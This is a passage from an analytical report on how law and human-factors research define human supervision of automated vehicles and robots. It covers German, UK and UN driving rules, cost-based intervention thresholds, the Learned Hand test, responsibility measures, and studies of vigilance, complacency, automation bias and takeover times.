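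It seems wrong to excuse someone who watches a slow and visible danger develop and doesn't brake. But most circumstances look obvious after a crash, and the fear of prosecution could lead careful drivers to watch constantly. A startled person may also steer into a worse accident. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The German test is defensible if courts limit it to signs that someone lawfully doing something else would notice and have time to act on. If courts extend it to everything an attentive driver would have seen, it becomes a Level 2 duty.

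### Supervising a vehicle that has no driver

Vehicles without a driver need a different arrangement. Germany's 2021 Act on autonomous driving allows them in approved areas, and requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. Under section 1f of the Road Traffic Act, the supervisor has four duties:

- When the vehicle proposes an alternative manoeuvre, the supervisor must assess it, and must approve it if the data are sufficient and it would not endanger traffic.
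- When the vehicle signals that someone should deactivate the driving function, the supervisor must do so without delay.
- The supervisor must assess the vehicle's reports on its own condition and take any measures needed for road safety.
- When the vehicle puts itself in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take any necessary safety measures.

Suppose a fallen branch blocks a lane and the only way past is across a solid white line. The vehicle stops and proposes to go round the branch. The supervisor looks at the camera images and approves or refuses, while the vehicle does the steering. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and stop safely if the manoeuvre would endanger someone. These duties therefore don't require the supervisor to have a driver's reflexes or to watch the road constantly.

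The statute makes this possible by giving the harder task to the vehicle, which must detect when it reaches one of its limits and then stop by itself in the safest place possible. The vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it for its own account) must ensure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks, which makes the keeper the deployer in many cases.

The UK gives the corresponding role to an organisation, a "licensed operator", which in this report's terms is closer to a deployer than to an individual operator. *Automated Driving Roles* describes it as having general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during journeys without a user-in-charge. This duty is wider than a German supervisor's because it includes detecting problems. If passengers call to say their vehicle is driving erratically, the company cannot reasonably ignore them just because the vehicle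 has reported no fault.

A remote supervisor cannot clear debris or help an injured passenger, so Japan's law provides for another person to go to the scene when the chief supervisor is working remotely. German law defines the technical supervisor by what the person can do, so the supervisor may be inside the vehicle or elsewhere.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum approved two parallel texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One, a global technical regulation, has no direct legal effect until countries adopt it in their own law. The other, draft UN Regulation 185, will bind the countries that apply it.

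Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months. The earliest it can be adopted is therefore the end of January 2027.

The texts depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but notes that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The main evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that the system presents no unreasonable risk, backed by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The designer must review the safety case before seeking approval, run an audited safety management system, and keep monitoring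 and reporting how the vehicles perform in use. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* also lists a prohibition on self-modification.

A safety case requires the designer to explain which failures a standard set of tests might miss and how the evidence covers them. Approval then depends heavily on the designer's imagination and candour, and on the assessor's ability to find gaps in the argument.

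*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules divide automated driving features into two types. The first needs a fallback user who resumes control when requested, and the second does not. The fallback user must be inside the vehicle. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the user must also be correctly seated, able to drive, and in contact with the steering control before the system finishes switching off. The system must confirm that the user is ready before it hands over control.

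Being ready to take over includes having looked at the road. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposed guidance on what counts as looking. The guidance divides the relevant area into zones that include the windscreen, mirrors, side windows and instrument display. A user may need to have looked at one or several of these, depending on the feature and the situation. Under Regulation 171, by contrast, looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. The difference is reasonable because someone about to take over needs to know the car's speed and status, whereas a driver already supervising should mostly be watching the road.

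If the fallback user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. A vehicle with no fallback user must reach that state without relying on anyone inside. Everyone in such a vehicle is a passenger with no duty to take over. UNECE's working group has left remote assistance for future work, so national rules such as section 1f still matter for people who assist these vehicles remotely.

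### Do better systems mean narrower duties?

These rules suggest that the human's duty narrows as a system gets better at detecting its own limits, from constant watching at Level 2 to no duty at all for a passenger in a driverless vehicle. The two delivery robots from the previous section show why. Robot A fails only at one marked crossing, so its designer could program it to stop there and request help. Robot B's designer could not do the same, because nobody knows what comes before its failures. A takeover request is useful only if the designer knows what comes before a failure and can program the machine to detect it.

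Recognising a limit is not enough, though. The machine must also be able to do something safe about it. Two cars might detect fog equally well, but one that can only switch itself off needs a person at the wheel, while one that can pull over by itself doesn't. What happens when the person fails to act is therefore part of each duty:

| Duty | Who must first notice the problem | If the person does nothing |
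|---|---|---|
| Watch all the time | The driver | The car keeps assisting unless it detects a fault, a limit or an inattentive driver |
| Respond to a takeover request | The car | The car stops itself |
| Respond to obvious signs | The driver, who may be doing something else | The car carries on |
| Answer a remote report | The vehicle | The vehicle stops or stays where it is |

The third duty, the exception to the pattern, applies when the car fails to recognise a limit and so neither alerts the driver nor stops on its own. Suppose that a fleet of Level 3 cars reaches its limits 1,000 times and detects 990 of them. Takeover requests cover those 990. In Germany, drivers share responsibility for the other ten, but only where the signs are obvious. In the UK, the user-in-charge has no corresponding duty, and the authorised self-driving entity must ensure that such cases are acceptably rare.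 The same car could therefore leave its user with different duties in the two countries.

The driver's duty to supervise narrows in steps, even when systems improve gradually. A Level 2 car that detects 90% of its limits is better than one that detects half, but its driver must still watch all the time, because the driver cannot tell when the car will miss one. The law can let the driver look away only when missed limits are rare enough for society to accept. UNECE's rules for Level 2 follow this logic, since the driver stays fully responsible even if the car can warn of an approaching limit.

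### A siren but no takeover request

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a film on the built-in screen. A siren sounds behind, or several cars ahead suddenly swerve, but the car issues no takeover request. The driver of a Level 2 car would have to deal with either event, but at Level 3 whether the driver must act depends on the country and on which event occurs.

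The siren is more likely to trigger the German duty, because a person can hear it without looking up. But the car may still be within its limits and about to make way, since Regulation 157 now requires cars to respond to emergency vehicles. If the driver knows from the manual that this model needs a person to make way for an ambulance, the duty begins with the siren. Otherwise, it probably begins when the siren is close and the car is plainly failing to make way. Someone who wears headphones that block out sirens may already have breached the duty to remain receptive.

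Under the new UN rules, the system itself should respond to the siren. The draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises says vehicles should be able to detect and follow instructions from police and others directing traffic, including instructions given by siren. A system with a fallback user may do this by handing over control. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives a similar example from the SAE standard, in which a car encounters emergency responders sending traffic off the motorway and issues a takeover request, giving the driver a clear signal to act on. If the car fails to detect the siren, these provisions do not help the driver, and national law determines whether the driver must take over.

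France appears to deal with the siren more directly. *Automated Driving Roles* notes that French law relieves drivers of specified responsibility while the system drives, except in emergencies or when the authorities give directions. This rule is clearer for drivers than the German one, because they can recognise an ambulance or a police officer without knowing the system's limits. In the UK, a user-in-charge who receives no request to take over can generally let the car respond to the siren without committing an offence for the way it drives.

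The case of the swerving cars is harder. Someone who is lawfully watching a film may not see them, and the German duty to remain receptive does not include a duty to keep checking the road. A driver who looks up will see that something is wrong, but not whether the car can handle it. The system is supposed to stop for obstacles, and the car may already be braking. At 90 km/h, it covers 100 metres in four seconds, and in that time the driver would have to understand the scene, decide that the system was failing and choose a better response. A court should hesitate to call those circumstances obvious. The case would be different if the driver had watched traffic swerve around a visible obstruction for half a minute.

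## How predictability changes the amount of supervision due

Traffic law specifies in advance when a human must intervene. Most other operators must judge for themselves whether a risk is large enough to act on. Stopping a system too often wastes money and can create new dangers, while stopping it too rarely allows preventable harm. Operators can decide when to intervene by comparing the expected losses from these two mistakes. Because those losses can differ between systems, two equally reliable systems can need very different supervision.

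### The intervention threshold

Suppose that stopping a robot costs c and that a failure would cause harm worth L. The robot has a probability p of failing, and a stop has a probability e of preventing the harm. If the operator does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If the operator stops the robot, the expected loss is c plus whatever harm the stop fails to prevent, p(1 − e)L. Stopping is cheaper when

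c + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p × e × L > c.

The operator should therefore intervene when p exceeds c/(eL). The cost c of an unneeded intervention can include more than money. Gaube and colleagues list effort, delay, damage to reputation and the harm that a mistaken intervention can do.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's medical version, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. This threshold varies. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

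The two delivery robots each fail once in 1,000 trips, but Robot A fails only at one marked crossing, while Robot B can fail anywhere. Suppose a failure costs 100,000 euros and a stop costs 200 euros, because someone must go out and guide the robot past the danger. Suppose also that a stop always prevents the failure (e = 1). The threshold is then 200/100,000, or 0.2%.

Robot A's risk is zero everywhere except at the crossing, where it is 10%, or 50 times the threshold. The operator must stop it at the crossing and can ignore it for the rest of the trip. Only 1% of trips use the crossing, so the stops cost an average of 2 euros per trip and prevent an expected loss of 100 euros per trip.

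Robot B's risk is 0.1% on every trip, which is below the threshold. The expected loss is 100 euros per trip, but a stop would cost 200 euros, so no stop is worth making. An operator who watches Robot B all day and never stops it has made no mistake, but the watching has not helped. Only a redesign or a warning signal can reduce the loss.

Raising the cost of a failure to 300,000 euros would lower the threshold to 0.067%, and the operator would have to stop Robot B on every trip. The operator would still have no useful role, because a robot that has to be stopped on every trip is not ready to run autonomously.

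### What a warning signal changes

Now suppose an engineer gives Robot B a sensor that sounds an alarm before 90% of failures and on 1% of the trips that would have gone well. In 100,000 trips, the alarm sounds before 90 of the 100 failures and on 999 of the 99,900 good trips. The risk after an alarm is therefore 90/1,089, or about 8.3%, which is 41 times the threshold. The operator now has a duty to stop the robot when the alarm sounds, although the robot is no more reliable than before. When the alarm is silent, the risk falls to about 0.01%, and the operator can attend to something else.

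Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, has names for the four possible outcomes. The 90 failures with an alarm are hits, and the 10 without one are misses. The 999 unneeded alarms are false alarms, and the 98,901 successful trips without an alarm are correct rejections.

Suppose the sensor measures wheel vibration, which tends to be stronger before a failure but also varies on good trips. Someone has to choose the level of vibration that sets off the alarm, known as the decision criterion. Lowering it produces more hits and more false alarms from the same sensor. A better sensor would separate readings before a failure from readings on good trips more clearly, an ability called discriminability or sensitivity.

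The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with two people taking a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. For the other, the figures are 98% and 50%. Their memories are equally good, but the second person is readier to answer "yes" and so gets fewer answers right overall.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best criterion, which multiplies the number of good trips per failure by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. For Robot B, a false alarm costs 200 euros, and a miss costs 99,800 euros more than a hit, because a hit still requires a stop. The criterion is therefore 999 × 200/99,800, or about 2, so the alarm should sound whenever a reading is at least twice as likely before a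 failure as on a good trip. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width, the engineer's original setting corresponds to a ratio of 6.6, which is too strict. Lowering it to 2 would catch about 95% of failures, with false alarms on 2.3% of good trips.

| Supervision | Stops per 100,000 trips | Failures not prevented | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, stop at the crossing | 1,000 | 0 | €2 |
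| Robot B, never stop | 0 | 100 | €100 |
| Robot B, stop every trip | 100,000 | 0 | €200 |
| Robot B, stop on the original alarm | 1,089 | 10 | €12 |
| Robot B, stop on the adjusted alarm | about 2,400 | about 5 | €10 |

The adjusted alarm is cheapest for Robot B only if the operator responds to every alarm, about 24 in 25 of which would be false. Even with a good warning, Robot B costs several times as much to supervise as Robot A, whose failures can be predicted without a sensor.

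### Time to act

An alarm creates a duty to stop the robot only if the operator can detect the problem, decide what to do and do it before the harm arrives. Suppose Robot B's alarm sounds 4 seconds before the robot rolls into traffic, and the operator needs 2 seconds to notice, 3 to decide and 1 to brake. The brakes come on 2 seconds too late, so e is zero and no level of risk makes the stop worthwhile.

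In practice these times vary, so e is the share of cases in which the person acts in time. When a stop is cheap, even a small e is enough to justify attempting it. After Robot B's original alarm, for example, a 200-euro stop is worth attempting if it has more than a 2.4% chance of working.

Waiting until it is clearer that something is wrong raises p but lowers e. Suppose that 100 robots drift towards the kerb, and that one of them will go over it into traffic. Stopping all 100 at once costs 20,000 euros and has, say, a 90% chance of stopping the dangerous one in time, which saves 90,000 euros on average. Waiting until only two still look dangerous reduces the cost to 400 euros, but if the chance of success has dropped to 10%, the average saving is only 10,000 euros. Acting early is much better here, even though 99 of the stops were unneeded.

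Predictability therefore gives the operator time as well as information. Robot A's crossing is on the map before the trip begins, so its operator can arrange a stop hours ahead. Gaube and colleagues note that operators have only the interval between a cue and a possible failure in which to intervene, and that they monitor less well when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems.

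### The Learned Hand test

US courts often weigh similar quantities to decide whether someone was negligent. The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal ruling by Judge Learned Hand. In January 1944, a barge carrying flour, the Anna C, was moored in New York harbour. Two men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines carelessly, and it and five other barges broke loose. A tanker's propeller then made a hole in the Anna C. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

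Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. B is the cost of keeping a person on watch, whereas c in the intervention threshold is the cost of a single stop. Hand's test therefore helps decide whether to post a supervisor, and the threshold helps decide when that supervisor must act.

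The formula has no term for whether the precaution would have worked, but the court considered this separately. It found no reason to think that the two men would have listened to a protest from the attendant, so it did not blame his absence for the breakaway. But if he had been on board afterwards, he could have found the leak and called for help. The owner could therefore recover all of the collision damage but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. In the terms used above, e was zero for the breakaway and close to one for the sinking. Robot B's operator may similarly be unable to prevent a failure but able to get the robot out of the road afterwards, and can have a duty to limit the damage without having a duty to prevent the failure.

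The Second Circuit also tied the amount of supervision to predictable changes in risk. The danger was greater in a storm or in a crowded harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. But Hand added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and the court required an attendant only during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away. It left open whether anyone had to be on board at night.

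Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the test does not work for opaque systems, because nobody can define the burden of checking them. If a hospital uses an AI tool to find tumours from patterns that no human eye can see, a doctor would need abilities that people do not have to verify its findings, so the burden (B) "approaches infinity". Courts may then assume from the accident itself that someone neglected a precaution.

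The warning about hindsight is sound. After Robot B has hit someone, the risk on that trip looks like 100%, but the operator could only have known that it was 0.1%. The claim about B is less convincing. A doctor is not negligent for skipping a check that could not reveal a mistake, but other precautions may still be worth their cost, such as a second type of scan or a trial on past patients whose outcomes are known. Likewise, nobody can usefully check Robot B's individual trips, but a redesign that halved its failure rate would save 50 euros per trip. A designer who could make that change for 20 euros per trip but did not would fail Hand's test.

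Htin also wants to keep negligence law and to replace the vague duty to watch with duties that a court can verify. For example, deployers would have to design the human role around people's mental limits, train operators for failures, and report serious failures to a central database. That data would help courts and insurers estimate P.

### Measuring the human share

A person can follow the intervention threshold perfectly and still have little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure that influence. If Y is the system's classification and X is the person's decision, the human share of causal responsibility is

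Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for an even choice between two options. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the person's decision once the system's output is known, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. The share is 0 if the output completely determines the decision and 1 if the decision is independent of the output.

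Suppose a system marks half of all parcels as dangerous, and its operator follows its advice nine times out of ten, whether or not the parcel is marked. H(X) and H(Y) are both 1, and H(X,Y) is 1.47, so the human share is 47%. If the operator followed the advice 99 times out of 100, the share would be 8%. The measure does not distinguish good influence from bad, since an operator who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 100%.

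Douer and Meyer used a model of a weapon system in which a person and a machine both classify objects as targets or non-targets, and calculated how a perfectly rational operator would behave. When the person and the machine serve the same goals and the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the human share falls below 20%. Without time pressure, the share is the same whether the person must approve each attack or may only veto it.

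Their 2019 experiments tested these predictions. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated system's classification. The experimenters varied how well the students and the system could tell good items from defective ones.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
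|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap was among students with low sensitivity who had a good system to help them. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often, which made the results worse. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

A second experiment, with 30 students, kept the system's sensitivity high but changed its criterion so that it flagged 65% of good items as defective. The predicted human share rose from 12% to 73%, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%. Across the six conditions in both experiments, predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. The model therefore predicts well when people will rely more or less on a system, but it underestimates how much weak supervisors interfere. The participants were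 mostly engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, so the exact shares may not apply in a control room.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. The sensor is right 99.975% of the time. If it is wrong, flushing ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels, while climbing up to look costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even when the operator suspects that milk remains, the chance is only about 0.22%, so the expected loss from flushing is about 11 shekels. The best policy is therefore always to trust the sensor, which makes the human share zero.

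Douer and colleagues then told five staff members about a case in which an operator followed this policy and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the action was mostly correct. The shift supervisor held the operator in the case fully responsible, and the production worker and two managers largely agreed with the supervisor. Five people at one factory are weak evidence of a general tendency, but their disagreement shows how easily an operator can be blamed for a sensible decision.

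However, the supervisor had a point when he said that the operator should have called him, because in the scenario he had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation included only two options, flushing and climbing. An operator who had doubts should have called him if the call cost less than 11 shekels' worth of time. What an operator should do, and how much the operator contributes, therefore depends on which actions are available. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions available to participants affected how responsible they judged the overseer to be, as well as the accuracy and speed of their decisions.

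The ResQu measure is an average over many decisions, so a low share of responsibility does not excuse a person who ignored a clear warning on one occasion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the model to single past events but leaves the effects of limited time to future work. Both versions need known probabilities. The original also assumes that the person and the system stay the same, so it can be applied to a continuously learning system only if someone keeps repeating the calculation.

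### What the calculations leave out

Deployers rarely know p as exactly as in these examples. By the 3/n rule, a new robot that has completed 1,000 trips without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, above the threshold of 0.2%. It would need about 1,500 such trips to bring that upper bound down to the threshold. If a failure could kill someone and L were 10 million euros, the threshold would be 0.002% and the robot would need 150,000 trips without a failure. Until then, its record alone cannot justify letting it run unaccompanied.

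Some duties do not depend on cost. The costs in such models can be medical or psychosocial as well as financial, as in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*. But if a model assigns a cost to an injury, enough small savings can outweigh it, which a right is meant to prevent. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not human review saves money. Douer and Meyer expect that humans will often contribute little to such reviews because they will rely largely on the system's output. If so, the reviews need improving, but their cost is not a reason to abandon the right.

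The calculations also add up losses without regard to who bears them. The company pays for stopping a delivery robot, while a pedestrian suffers the injury. If the company expects to pay for only half of the harm, its threshold doubles to 0.4%. An operator whose manager counts unneeded stops will tend to stop the robot too rarely, and one who expects the blame for every accident will tend to stop it too often. Even if everyone applies the threshold correctly, Robot B without a warning signal will cause harm about once in 1,000 trips. The victim has no good claim against an operator who was right not to stop it, and must seek compensation from the designer or deployer.

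## What people can and cannot do when they monitor a machine

An intervention threshold is useful only if the operator notices the signs of a failure in time. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people notice such signs. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which the machine fails far more often than a working system would. Records from real roads are closer to what operators face, but they are harder to interpret because researchers don't control when the machine fails or what the person is doing when it does.

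### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which occurred 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of the pointer's movements.

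People missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance did not recover during the rest of a two-hour session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews published by the US National Academies, gives the drop as about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline after that. Many later experiments found the same pattern, called the vigilance decrement, in other tasks. At least half of the loss usually occurs in the first 15 minutes.

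A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call urging the participant to try harder did the same for a time, although waiting for the call had made people worse at the task overall. Mackworth also told some participants that an aircraft on a second display was about to enter a danger zone and that they should expect more signals while it was there, but this made no difference. Employers should not expect much from telling operators that their work is important and that they must stay alert.

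Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at monitoring over time. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, people may become less able to tell a signal from its background, become less willing to report a doubtful one, or stop attending to the display altogether. These explanations are hard to distinguish in the results because a daydreaming person reports neither real signals nor false ones, much like someone who has become very cautious. The difference matters to a deployer because a clearer display doesn't help a person who isn't looking at it.

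Rare events are harder to catch from the start. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, a row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and participants had to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were rarer, people caught a smaller proportion of them and raised fewer false alarms. This caution is partly sensible, because a doubtful sign of a rare event usually means nothing. But someone supervising a very reliable machine will therefore tend to dismiss the few signs that do matter.

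The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied Mackworth's result to industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks include watching the automation, which nobody can do well for long when little happens, and taking over in an emergency, using skills that have faded for lack of practice. An alarm can replace some of the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Bainbridge did not think that making operators keep a log would help either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the Royal Majesty did this every hour for a day and a half, reassured because an alarm stayed silent.

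### Steady and unsteady machines

Bainbridge also expected operators to stop monitoring a machine effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested a version of this idea with 40 people in two experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the first experiment.

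Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions moved a gauge's pointer off centre. The computer corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

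For some participants, the computer caught the same share of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

| Computer's reliability | Malfunctions left to the person in each block | Total over the first ten blocks | Person's detection of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 2 | 20 | Stayed low |
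| Constant, 56.25% | 7 | 70 | Stayed low |
| Alternating | 2 or 7 | 45 | Above 80% after the fourth block |

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed. For the last two blocks, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring. People who had worked with a constant computer then improved, but they still caught fewer malfunctions than those who had worked with an alternating one.

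The number of failures a person had seen does not explain the result. Participants whose computer always caught 56.25% of the malfunctions faced more misses than the alternating group but still did worse. Performance did not differ significantly between the two constant levels either. Parasuraman and his co-authors suggest that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that unchanging experience reinforces that view. On this account, a machine whose reliability varies would make people less likely to settle on a fixed view.

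In this experiment, a steady record did make people worse monitors. The finding is awkward for anyone who wants machines to be predictable, although the constant computer was predictable only in its failure rate. Participants had a settled impression of how good it was, but they did not know when to look because, as with Robot B, which can fail anywhere, they could not tell what it would miss next. If they had known that the computer always missed malfunctions on one particular gauge, they would have had a reason to watch that gauge.

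The experiment had 24 people in four conditions (the alternating group had two starting points), so it could easily have missed a real difference between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability. Even the better computer missed one malfunction in eight, which hardly any deployer would accept. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but the experiment did not test this.

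In the second experiment of the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. The complacency seen in the first experiment therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. Mackworth's participants got worse over time even when the clock was their only task, but they were watching for a skipped step, which is over in an instant. A wandering pointer stayed visible for ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every few seconds would still catch it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect longer-lasting signals better, up to about four seconds, so failures that stay visible are much easier to supervise than brief ones.

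### Does more automation make failures worse?

Machines can take over different amounts of a task. A hospital system might only flag a patient's abnormal symptoms, or it might also diagnose the illness, choose a drug and give it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a 2014 meta-analysis by several of them that compared lower and higher degrees of automation across 18 experiments. With more automation, people and machines together performed better when the automation worked, but worse when it failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

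On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and four of those found no decline. The trade-off looked steepest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. This is plausible because a person who still has to choose the action must keep following the situation, but only two experiments of that kind measured performance after a breakdown.

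Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same effect among licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale simulator. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and did not handle failures any worse.

In their reply, Wickens and his co-authors object that the automation in that simulator never failed. It guided the crews through a procedure, and the fault was a broken valve in the plant. Working automation might well help people deal with such a fault. They add that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased. The first objection is strong. But Wickens and his co-authors also concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they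 regard the question as open. Until someone tests professional crews with automation that itself breaks down, the lumberjack effect is better supported for novices doing simple tasks than for the people who run power stations.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Operators can also accept a machine's output even when they see evidence that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. The second officer of the Royal Majesty, who did not act on the lookouts' reports, may be an example.

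Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans, with and without advice from an AI system. The advice raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Of the mistakes that remained, 45.5% were cases of automation bias, in which the AI's advice had led the clinician into error. Clinicians at every level of expertise made such mistakes. Per 100 scans, clinicians made about 13 errors on their own and fewer than four with the AI, of which one or two were due to automation bias. Giving up the AI to avoid automation bias would therefore have made them less accurate overall.

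People can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that is right, as the weaker student inspectors did in Douer and Meyer's experiments. Gaube and colleagues warn that people overseeing a system can introduce their own errors and biases as well as miss the system's.

A reviewer improves a system's results only by fixing more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as the system improves, so a reviewer who once helped can start to make the results worse without changing how they work. Suppose a system is right in 960 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects half of its 40 errors but overrules 3% of its right answers will fix 20 errors and introduce about 29. To improve the results, the reviewer must overrule fewer than about 2.1% of the right answers. If the system improves to 990 in 1,000 and the reviewer still catches half the errors, that limit falls to about 0.5%.

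### Taking back control of a car

Many experiments have measured how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car, but they differ in what they count as resuming control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel. That takes about the same time in easy and difficult situations, probably because it is largely a reflex. Liang, Calvert and van Lint prefer to stop at the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way.

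A 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases from 129 studies found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds after the request. The averages of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most of these studies used simulators. For 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds. People may react faster on real roads, but test drivers paid to watch the road would also react faster than someone who had been reading.

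The surroundings also affect the time. In one of the experiments in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A telephone conversation added less than half a second in either kind of traffic. In another, young people who were reading took 3.61 seconds and older people who were reading took 4.33, although other studies found no difference between age groups.

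A minority of drivers take far longer than the rest to take back control of the car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A takeover request timed for the average driver would therefore give many others too little time.

A driver who has started to steer may not yet understand the traffic. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite on-road research from 2024 in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 540 metres in 15 seconds. UN Regulation 157 normally gives drivers at least 10 seconds to take over, which is ample for the average first input but too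 short for attention to recover in that research. Understanding the situation also takes more than looking at the road, so gaze gives at best a rough idea of when a driver has regained awareness.

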